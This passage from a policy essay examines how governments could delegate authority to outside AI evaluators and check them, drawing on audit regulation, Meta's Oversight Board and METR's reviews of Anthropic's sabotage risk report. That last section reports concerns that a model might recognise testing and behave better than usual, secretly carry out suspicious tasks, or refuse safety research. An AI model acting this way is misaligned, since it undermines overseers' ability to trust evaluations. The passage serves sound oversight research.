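Nobody has given an AI evaluator such power, and the main American proposals leave it with the government. California's report recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its successors. Dario Amodei proposes similar federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

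Amodei's proposal gives evaluators more security than Leicht's informal version, because a company couldn't ask them to leave. It also makes their findings matter more. Someone has to decide whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last one, and an evaluator that wanted slower progress could lean towards saying yes. A wrong yes would delay a developer by up to three months, so its competitors would also have a strong interest in the answer.

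A short delay is much safer to delegate than a ban. Suppose the state agency lets its evaluator hold a model for 30 days, at a cost of $1 million, and only the agency can extend the hold. If the evaluator needlessly stops the model with a 1% risk, the state loses $1 million instead of $5 million. The hold also gives the agency time to review the evidence and the developer time to fix the problem. The evaluator would need a limit on how often it could impose holds, or it could use a series of them as a ban.

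Still, one argument for giving a group a permanent power to block is that developers may take the group's threats seriously when they would ignore the agency's, as in the earlier example of the $10 million repair.

### Objections to private verifiers

Nobody elects a verifier, and voters can't remove one whose decisions they dislike. Supporters of regulatory markets reply that elected governments set the goals and verifiers only work out how to meet them. This reply is more convincing when the goals are precise. A law requiring that fewer than 2% of attempts to break into a hospital network succeed, when testers have forty hours, would leave a verifier little to decide. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have made private bodies responsible for ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk". The state would have set minimum requirements for their plans, but the bodies would still have had a large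 say in what was acceptable.

When private groups help make rules, American courts have considered who makes the final decision. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and most miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A legislature that wants to use private verifiers can follow the second approach by voting on the risk threshold itself and letting a public body reverse the verifiers' decisions. Leicht's plan most easily meets the objection that private groups have final authority, because its evaluators don't make any decisions.

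A more practical worry is that developers will shop for lenient verifiers. Ball wants private bodies to compete on cost and technical standards, but the developers are their customers. Issuers of securities also chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated them, and the ratings were too generous. A government can withdraw a bad verifier's authority, and SB 813 requires the state to prepare procedures for doing so when a verifier has a conflict of interest or misrepresents something in a report.

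But the state could struggle to notice a lenient verifier. SB 813 requires each verifier to send the state a yearly report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but doesn't require it to disclose how many companies it assessed or how many passed. The bill also lets developers choose their verifier and try another if they don't like the result. Announcing every assessment when it begins, as suggested earlier, would help here too.

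If every certificate gives the same protection in court, a developer has little legal reason to pay for a strict verifier. Under California's final wording, a court can give a careful audit a lot of weight and a careless one almost none. Because this makes the protection less certain, it may discourage some developers from volunteering, but those that do volunteer have a reason to choose a verifier that a judge would respect. California's version seems better than an automatic presumption of care, at least until verifiers have a track record.

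Large companies might also use audits to keep out smaller rivals. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws, while a software trade association opposed them because the state was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready. Axios reports that when Amodei published his November plan, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

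A company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it, so support from OpenAI and Amodei doesn't show that the rules are bad. The strictest duties in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small companies avoid most of the cost. Voluntary schemes don't protect small companies this way. If hospitals and insurers insist on a verifier's seal, a small developer will have to buy one even if the law doesn't require it.

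The people who write the criteria could do more damage than the price. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the tests work, but they could favour criteria that suit their employers' systems. The same problem arose in North Carolina, where practising dentists controlled the state's dental board, which told people who weren't dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the board could face antitrust action because the state wasn't actively supervising it. California's agency has the final say over the criteria and should use that power, for example by asking small developers what each proposed requirement would cost them.

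### Matching authority to conditions

The state agency can give its evaluator more authority over some decisions than others. It could let the evaluator design the hospital test within a fixed range of hours, publish the results, and hold a model for 30 days if it fails. The legislature would set the 2% threshold, and the agency would decide on any longer restriction. This would use the evaluator's knowledge where it is greatest and limit the harm its caution could cause.

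| Authority | Conditions that justify it |
|---|---|
| Advice | The agency has staff who can follow the evidence and enough time to decide each case. The group's goals can be very different if it reports its findings honestly. |
| Published verification | The group has good access, the company can't veto the report, and the report separates findings from the verdict. |
| Verification with legal consequences | The government has set a specific standard, developers can't hide failed assessments, and courts can give a poor audit little weight. |
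| Writing the standard | The group knows much more than the agency, the agency knows roughly how their goals differ, and it can cap and revise what the group demands. |
| Temporary power to block | A delay costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and the block ends unless the agency renews it. |
| Permanent power to block | Elected officials have set the risk threshold but would be tempted not to enforce it, developers can usually fix what fails, and they can appeal to someone independent. |

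## Using several groups and overseeing them

However much authority the state agency gives to outsiders, it could consult several evaluators, including some that disagree with each other, and somebody else could check their work. Extra groups are useful only if they make different mistakes, which may be hard to arrange in AI.

### Why opposed groups can reveal more than a neutral one

Suppose a developer tells the agency that its safeguards stopped 190 of 200 attempts to break into the hospital's network. This is true, but the developer leaves out that any customer can switch the safeguards off. An evaluator that wants stricter rules has good reason to mention it. That evaluator might leave out that the testers started with a password real attackers wouldn't have, but the developer will point this out, so the agency learns both facts without having to find either itself.

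The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed such cases in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties can leave things out but can't lie. Even a naive decision-maker reaches the decision she would make if she knew everything, as long as, for every wrong decision, some well-informed party prefers the right one. That party will give her the missing facts.

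A neutral group wouldn't hide anything, but it may not search hard enough on both sides. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose the agency will keep its usual test unless someone finds a good reason to make it stricter or milder. Finding each kind of reason takes a separate search, with a 50% chance of success. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and the test stays the same. The agency can't see how hard anyone searched, so it gives an evaluator credit only when the test changes.

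A neutral evaluator has a 50% chance of credit whether it makes one search or both, because the second search is as likely to cancel an earlier discovery as to produce the only one. It therefore has no reason to make the second search. The agency could instead hire two evaluators, one that gets credit only for a stricter test and one that gets credit only for a milder test. Each has a 25% chance of credit if both search and no chance if it doesn't search, so both will search if the credit is valuable enough.

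AI evaluators' reputations might work like this, although their contracts don't. An evaluator that discovers something alarming gets headlines, and it may lose that attention if it investigates further and finds out why the discovery doesn't matter.

These arguments fail if nobody can check the claims. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI catastrophe debate for weeks with sceptics who had good forecasting records. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. Most of their disagreement was about the distant future, so neither side could produce a fact that settled it. By contrast, a dispute about whether customers can switch off a safeguard takes an afternoon to resolve.

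Both sides also need access to the evidence. A developer always has it, but its critics see only what the developer allows. A company with thousands of employees can also answer a two-page finding with 2,000 pages, so the agency should set the same page limit for everyone and give each side a chance to reply. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audits record the company's objections and show readers how the auditor dealt with them.

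A developer and its evaluator may both prefer not to mention facts that embarrass them, such as the evaluator having had only three days for the work. The agency has to ask about these facts itself or find a third group that would gain from revealing them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks frontier developers to let in several organisations with differing viewpoints and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. But most well-known evaluators were founded to study the dangers of AI, so for the hospital test, the agency might learn more by pairing one of them with a hospital association that wants the software and has hired its own testers.

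### When extra groups barely help

Suppose instead that several groups want roughly the same thing, and the agency plans to average their estimates of how often a new model would get into a hospital's network. Each estimate typically misses by *s* percentage points (its standard error). The correlation *r* measures how far the groups' errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With *n* groups, the standard error of the average is

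s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

If *s* is 10 and there are four groups, the average misses by 5 points when *r* is 0 but by 8.8 points when *r* is 0.7. When *r* is 0.7, the average of four groups is only about as accurate as the average of 1.3 independent ones.

| Number of groups | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
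| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Two independent groups are therefore more accurate on average than any number of groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.7. If two groups tended to err in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, their average would miss by 5 points, the same as the average of four independent groups. This is another reason to look for groups with opposed leanings.

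Nobody has published a good estimate of *r* for AI evaluators, but there are several reasons to think it is high.

The groups share **methods**. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, concentrates on reusing existing automated tests. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. Reusing tests saves money and makes results easier to compare, but everyone who uses a test will miss whatever it misses.

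A joint report can also rest on the work of very few people. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that in three joint testing exercises by the network's members, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The automated judges that scored the answers were least reliable in Kiswahili, and listing more countries on the report wouldn't have made them more reliable.

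Staff also move between these groups. Conrad Stosz once ran the American government's testing centre, according to the page for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* launch event. He later joined Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, and became the lead author of a standard for the whole field. The British institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers.

The groups' **funders** also overlap. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded both Epoch AI and METR's predecessor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, accuses members of the AI Evaluator Forum of having substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the groups and the industry. Even if donors never interfere, they choose which groups survive, and they may prefer groups that share their view of the risks.

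The AI models that help evaluators may soon become a newer source of shared error. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and Redwood Research had so much material when they investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The paper describes those analysis agents as often unreliable. Two evaluators that use the same model to read the same logs could easily overlook the same incident.

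The agency can reduce the correlation by asking each group to write down its estimate before seeing the others' and by having at least one group design its own test. It should also check that the groups are estimating the same thing. For example, Apollo's work on deception and SecureBio's work on biological risks don't provide a second opinion on a hospital's network.

### Agreeing on audits without agreeing on goals

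Groups with different goals can still want the same institution. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University describe a feud between AI "doomers", who fear extreme risks such as human extinction, and "ethicists", who care more about present harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. Many ethicists see talk of extinction as hype that distracts from what companies are already doing, while many doomers consider present harms trivial by comparison. But Arnold and Toner point out that both camps have called for third-party audits. An auditor with access to a company's records could look for both dangerous abilities and discrimination, and neither camp trusts companies to assess themselves.

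They found other shared interests, including better ways to measure AI systems, a public record of incidents, more expertise in government and clear rules about who pays for harm. Someone can support all of these without deciding which camp is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a practice without agreeing on why.

The agreement is harder to maintain once the auditor starts work. If the state agency can pay for 400 hours of testing, one camp might want to spend them all on cyberattacks, and the other on whether the model gives worse medical advice to some patients. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes little agreement about the main risks. The legislature will have to divide the hours itself or give each camp some to spend.

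Involving both camps gives the agency a useful check, because each would notice if the auditor quietly dropped the risk it cares about. But their joint support is weak evidence that audits work, since both already wanted more regulation. The evidence would be stronger if a group that usually opposes regulation examined some audits and decided they were worth the cost.

### Standards and accreditation for evaluators

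Someone also has to check the evaluators. Evaluators now mostly do this themselves, through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters and discloses which versions it received. It never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it chooses its own methods and interprets the results itself. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If it removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

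An agency can use AEF-1 as a checklist straight away, but the evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and it is voluntary. Bak-Coleman argues that it also has large gaps. He says it covers staff's current jobs with developers but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that it calls for disclosure if a competitor owns the evaluator but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling it. He also says it is too lenient about family and friends, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

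The forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few questions, but it can't remove the fear of losing future access, because the developer controls that access. The forum's September letter is stricter about business ties and says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. That would seem to rule out Accenture, which has a billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic.

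**Accreditation** would let an outside body decide who is qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They would also train academics, who already have many of the necessary skills. The EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence external evaluators should have. The need is most urgent in Illinois, where Bramwell (2026) complained in an accounting trade publication column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the state had ordered audits from a profession that doesn't yet exist.

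Many of the people calling for accreditation would profit from it. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI audits, wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes the accreditation programme, has co-authors from the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions.

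They have a point about undercutting, as Gujarat's cheap reports showed. But accreditation can shut out competitors. If it rewards years of experience in financial or security auditing, established firms will pass easily and a small group that is excellent at testing AI models may not. The agency could avoid much of this problem by testing skill directly, for example by giving every applicant a model with 20 planted weaknesses and accrediting those who find at least 15.

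Any standard an accreditor uses will go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards for AI audits can do more harm than good, because people keep writing inconsistent ones that soon become obsolete. They note that a standard written for ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. In early 2023, for example, the program AutoGPT started using language models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that audits of those models hadn't anticipated.

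Manheim and colleagues want a permanent standards board that keeps revising its methods. The board would have auditors look at how a company builds its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power. Because the board could loosen a standard as quickly as it could tighten one, the legislature should require it to publish its reasons and invite objections before it removes a requirement.

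### Evidence from the PCAOB

A standards board can write good rules without knowing whether anyone follows them. Arnold and Toner, like Brundage and colleagues, want an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the paperwork from some of a firm's audits to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion.

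Several studies suggest that these inspections improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors into their countries. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such difference between the two groups before inspections began.

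This is good evidence, though weaker than the randomised experiment in Gujarat, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways. More warnings could also mean that auditors became overcautious. But investors seem to have found audited accounts more believable under the new system. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, used the system's gradual introduction to show that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the PCAOB oversaw their auditors.

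Oversight also drove some auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed. The United States had enough other auditors to do without them. But if similar rules led three AI evaluators to quit, there might be nobody left to test for some risks, so an AI overseer should probably start by publishing its criticisms and add fines later.

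In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits its overseer, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB, and they brought confidential information with them. This could happen more easily in AI, where the overseer, the evaluators and the developers would all hire from the same small group of experts.

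Politicians can threaten an overseer too. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the idea. To make an AI overseer harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues recommend varied funding, many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Involving several governments would protect the overseer from a single hostile one, but governments that disagree about AI could leave seats empty for years.

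Under any of these proposals, an AI overseer would need access to the same evidence as the evaluator it is checking, and a law would have to grant that access. The PCAOB can demand an auditor's records, but much of an AI evaluator's evidence is confidential and may never leave the developer's offices.

### Depending on METR or the UK AI Security Institute

Evaluators are easier to oversee when others can replace them. METR did the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic in March 2026, and did the next one, at OpenAI, with Redwood Research. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz calls them good choices but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

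METR's experience at both companies should make it better at spotting what one does worse than the other. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will miss it at both. An agency that depends on METR also can't credibly threaten to replace it. States could reduce this dependence by paying newer groups to work alongside METR for a year before the states need them.

Some people would rather rely on one good evaluator. An article from the think tank CEPA argues that the UK AI Security Institute is the best place for governments to get an independent appraisal. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has access to secret national security information that companies lack. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. The institute also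 publishes testing tools that others can use, and Britain became coordinator of the international network in December 2025 (DSIT, 2025). A common reference point could also spare developers a dozen incompatible tests.

The Google Public Policy Fellow who wrote the article admits that the institute can't impose decisions on anyone and doesn't cover every risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, doubts that any single evaluator could set standards for the world. Britain also has its own goals, such as attracting AI companies. If ten governments copy the institute's estimate, their estimates have a correlation of 1 and count as only one estimate.

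The institute would work better as a source of shared measurements than as a shared judge. Each government could run the institute's test, so that results are comparable, and add its own test that checks for something different. If the two results disagree, the government knows where to investigate next. For hospitals, the state agency could use the British test for break-ins and add a small test designed around the software its own hospitals use.

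### Rotation and random second reviews

Evaluators who work with the same developer for years will come to understand the company's systems but may also become too friendly with the people who run them. Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating evaluators to prevent this. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to be replaced after five years, and European law requires many companies to change audit firms after about ten.

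Rotation isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's old system required it too, but factories chose the replacements. Also, when an evaluator is replaced, its knowledge of the developer is lost. A regulator could have two groups at each developer, on overlapping three-year terms, and replace one of them every 18 months. The new group could learn from the one that stays, but it should write down its own first impressions before hearing the other group's explanations.

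**Random second reviews**, like those in Gujarat, don't require anyone to leave. Suppose an evaluator carries out ten assessments a year and a public body has another team repeat two of them, chosen at random. If the evaluator falsified five, there is a 78% chance that the other team repeats at least one of those. If it falsified only one, the chance is 20%. Rechecking a fifth of the work was enough in Gujarat because auditors took many readings. Because there are so few frontier models, and so much is at stake in each, an AI regulator should probably repeat half the assessments, or all of those for the most capable models.

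The second team needs the same access as the first and shouldn't know the first team's conclusion. For a judgement such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, the second team could work from the same confidential evidence without repeating the interviews. If competent teams often reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the agency should trust each team less, even if all are honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing how often auditors agree in such cases, as a measure of audit quality.

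A second team can also help to estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses on the first team's list, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all the weaknesses, so the total is about 30. The teams found 25 between them, which leaves about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams searched independently and that all the weaknesses are about equally easy to find. If the teams used the same tools, their lists would overlap more, and the agency would underestimate how many weaknesses remained.

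## Responding when the guidance conflicts with one's own aims

Suppose the state agency has chosen its evaluator carefully, and the evaluator now recommends restricting a model that local hospitals want to buy. The governor's office is unhappy, and the developer insists the evaluator is wrong. The agency will most want to stop deferring at this point, when it is least likely to judge fairly whether it should. It therefore needs a procedure that it wrote before anyone knew what the evaluator would recommend.

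### A procedure for disagreeing

The agency should first identify whether the disagreement is about a fact, the risk threshold, or scope, meaning which risks and models the decision should cover. To tell a factual disagreement from one about thresholds, the agency can ask whether it would still disagree if it accepted the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the agency's threshold for restricting a model is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If the evaluator estimates a 3% chance and the agency's staff estimate 1%, the dispute is about a fact, because the agency would also restrict the model if it accepted the 3% estimate.

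A dispute about scope might arise if the law covers only break-ins and the evaluator objects that the model gives patients bad medical advice. The agency can leave the objection out of its decision, but should publish it and pass it to whoever regulates medical advice.

Officials will be tempted to classify a factual objection as a difference in values, because they can overrule a difference in values without proving anything. The agency should therefore show the evaluator how it classified the objection, and treat the objection as factual if the two sides can't agree.

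The agency should then reply publicly by a deadline. For each objection, it should say whether it accepts the point, rejects it or needs more evidence, explain any rejection, and say when it will act. A thirty-day deadline would fit the temporary hold suggested earlier. In that example, a month's delay cost $1 million, while a 3% chance of a $500 million attack has an expected cost of $15 million, so it makes sense to keep the hold in place while the objections are debated.

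For disputed facts, the agency should **get a second review** under the same rules as the random second reviews described earlier. It should promise beforehand to publish the result whatever it is, and decide how to combine the two estimates. Suppose it decides to average them, and the second team estimates 1.4%. The average with the original 3% is 2.2%, so the agency has to restrict the model. If it hadn't chosen a method beforehand, it would probably have found reasons to prefer the second team's lower estimate. A second review can't settle a disagreement about thresholds, because the agency would only be looking for a group that shares its values.

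Finally, the agency should **override the evaluator only on grounds fixed in advance**, such as these:

- the evaluator's own estimate is below the threshold the legislature has set
- the second review found an error that changes the result
- the objection concerns something outside the agency's legal powers
- a restriction would endanger more patients than the model does, for example because hospitals already depend on it.

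A named official should sign each override and publish the reason, and the override should expire after 90 days unless someone renews it.

The list doesn't include raising the threshold after hearing the estimate. If this case persuades legislators that 2% is too strict, they can change the threshold for all later models. Changing it for only one model will lead other developers to expect the same treatment, and they may not bother to fix their own models. A fixed list of grounds will sometimes lead to a bad decision in a case nobody foresaw. The legislature could still vote for an exception, which would be slow and public enough to discourage casual use.

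### METR's two reviews of the sabotage report

Anthropic and METR went through something like the first two steps in early 2026. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible.

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 11 February. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR then wrote a second review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and a document with the same title covers the March version.

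METR agreed with the risk rating both times but had two major objections to the argument. One was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. The model could have recognised it was being tested and behaved better than usual, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The other was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

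After the revision, METR dropped two objections it had classed as significant and six it had classed as minor. The first significant objection was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR thought they could also come from earlier stages. The second was that Anthropic should state more clearly, and in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Once it had dropped the first objection, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

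Both major objections remained. Anthropic could improve its reasoning in six days by rewriting the text, but it would have needed new experiments to rule out that the model behaved well only because it was being tested.

METR dropped or softened other objections after Anthropic gave it more information. METR had questioned why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and withdrew the point when Anthropic privately explained the cause. Anthropic also admitted that one of its experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks secretly. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

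Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews but didn't use it. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR (2026) recommended that people read the review of the original draft, which is good practice because readers can't always tell from a revised report how weak the first draft was.

### METR's finding on automated R&D

Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In this second case, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

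Anthropic's main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees. The company had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low.

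Five of the 16 participants had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore 15 people saying "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording could have nudged employees towards low answers, as could contacting only the people with worrying answers. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those people, though it saw only summaries of its conversations with them.

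METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. AI could speed up research enormously while people still directed it, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements, so in its updated review it dropped one significant and one minor objection and kept the rest. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating an important field during months of public use. With Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

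The main objections from both cases can be classified as the procedure requires:

| METR's objection | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from one stage of training | Fact | METR dropped it after the revision |
| Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use | Fact | Remained |
| A small staff survey can't show the limits of the model's abilities | Fact | Remained |
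| The low rating for similar models should depend on no other major developer using Claude heavily | Scope | Remained |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Fact | METR expected a correction |
| Anthropic considered only full automation of research | Scope | Remained |

None of these objections is about the risk threshold. They don't come from METR being more cautious than Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't have answered any of them by saying that it tolerates more risk.

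Anthropic later moved towards METR's position on the last one. The warning threshold it was using by August measures how much AI has sped up research. METR may have influenced that change, but Anthropic could also have made it because its older tests had stopped being useful.

The two cases show that Anthropic was willing to correct its arguments, but they are a weak test of whether it would follow unwelcome guidance. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, METR never asked Anthropic to withdraw it, and the rating stayed the same. METR's agreement also relied on the model's weeks or months of public use without a disaster. A state agency deciding before a release wouldn't have that track record, so it should pay more attention to METR's criticism of the evidence than to its agreement with the conclusion.

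### What Meta does with its Oversight Board's advice

Meta has dealt with unwelcome guidance for much longer. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, reviews what the company removes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads and what it leaves up. The Board has issued decisions since January 2021.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions about whether particular posts stay up. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, but Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page says these aren't binding. Meta promises only to consider them and reply publicly within 60 days. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, the Board says Meta has kept its promises to honour the decisions and respond publicly to the recommendations.

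The Board's binding power covers very little. In 2024, the Board received about 558,000 appeals and issued 65 decisions. Meta can accept losing a dispute over one post, but following a recommendation might mean changing how it treats billions of posts.

The two organisations count Meta's record on recommendations differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that it had committed to implementing 80% of 326 recommendations, or to exploring whether it could, by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives a headline figure of 74% of 317, which includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. The Board's detailed count, from August 2025, is more useful:

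| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out fully | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out partly | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, left out or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

These add up to 315, two short of the Board's total. By the strictest standard, Meta had fully carried out about a fifth of the recommendations, or a third if we include partial changes. The true share is probably higher, because some of the others were recent and Meta may have done some of the work without publishing proof. But the Board says in its five-year report that Meta has "implemented 75%", which its own table doesn't support. The Board has a reason to be generous too, because it wants to show that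 it makes a difference.

The definition of "complete" explains part of the gap. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, with its Content Library, the Board asked it to make sure researchers didn't lose out. The test was a survey in which at least 75% of users said they could reasonably continue their research or do new work. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked this recommendation as complete, citing improvements and user feedback but no such survey. An AI regulator should attach a test and a date to each recommendation it accepts, as the Board did, but should also let the evaluator decide whether the regulator has passed the test.

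Meta has also made some of its biggest changes without asking the Board first. In January 2025 it cut back professional fact-checking and loosened its rules on discussing immigration and gender identity. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports the Board's complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta later asked for advice on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. But by September 2026 it was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checking, and the Board was warning that they weren't good enough to replace it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

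A company that must reply to guidance can still delay acting on it. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election protections work. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as how many accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had meanwhile wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during another election campaign.

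The Board survives these arguments partly because Meta can't take back the money it has already committed, which will fund the Board through 2027. Meta can still decide not to fund it after that.

### Whether companies supported compulsory audits

A company that invites outsiders in can usually ask them to leave, so its position on compulsory audits is better evidence of how much scrutiny it will accept. Three state bills offer a partial test of the two developers that have said the most about outside evaluation:

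| Bill | Outside audits | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Yearly from 2026 | Said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it | Opposed |
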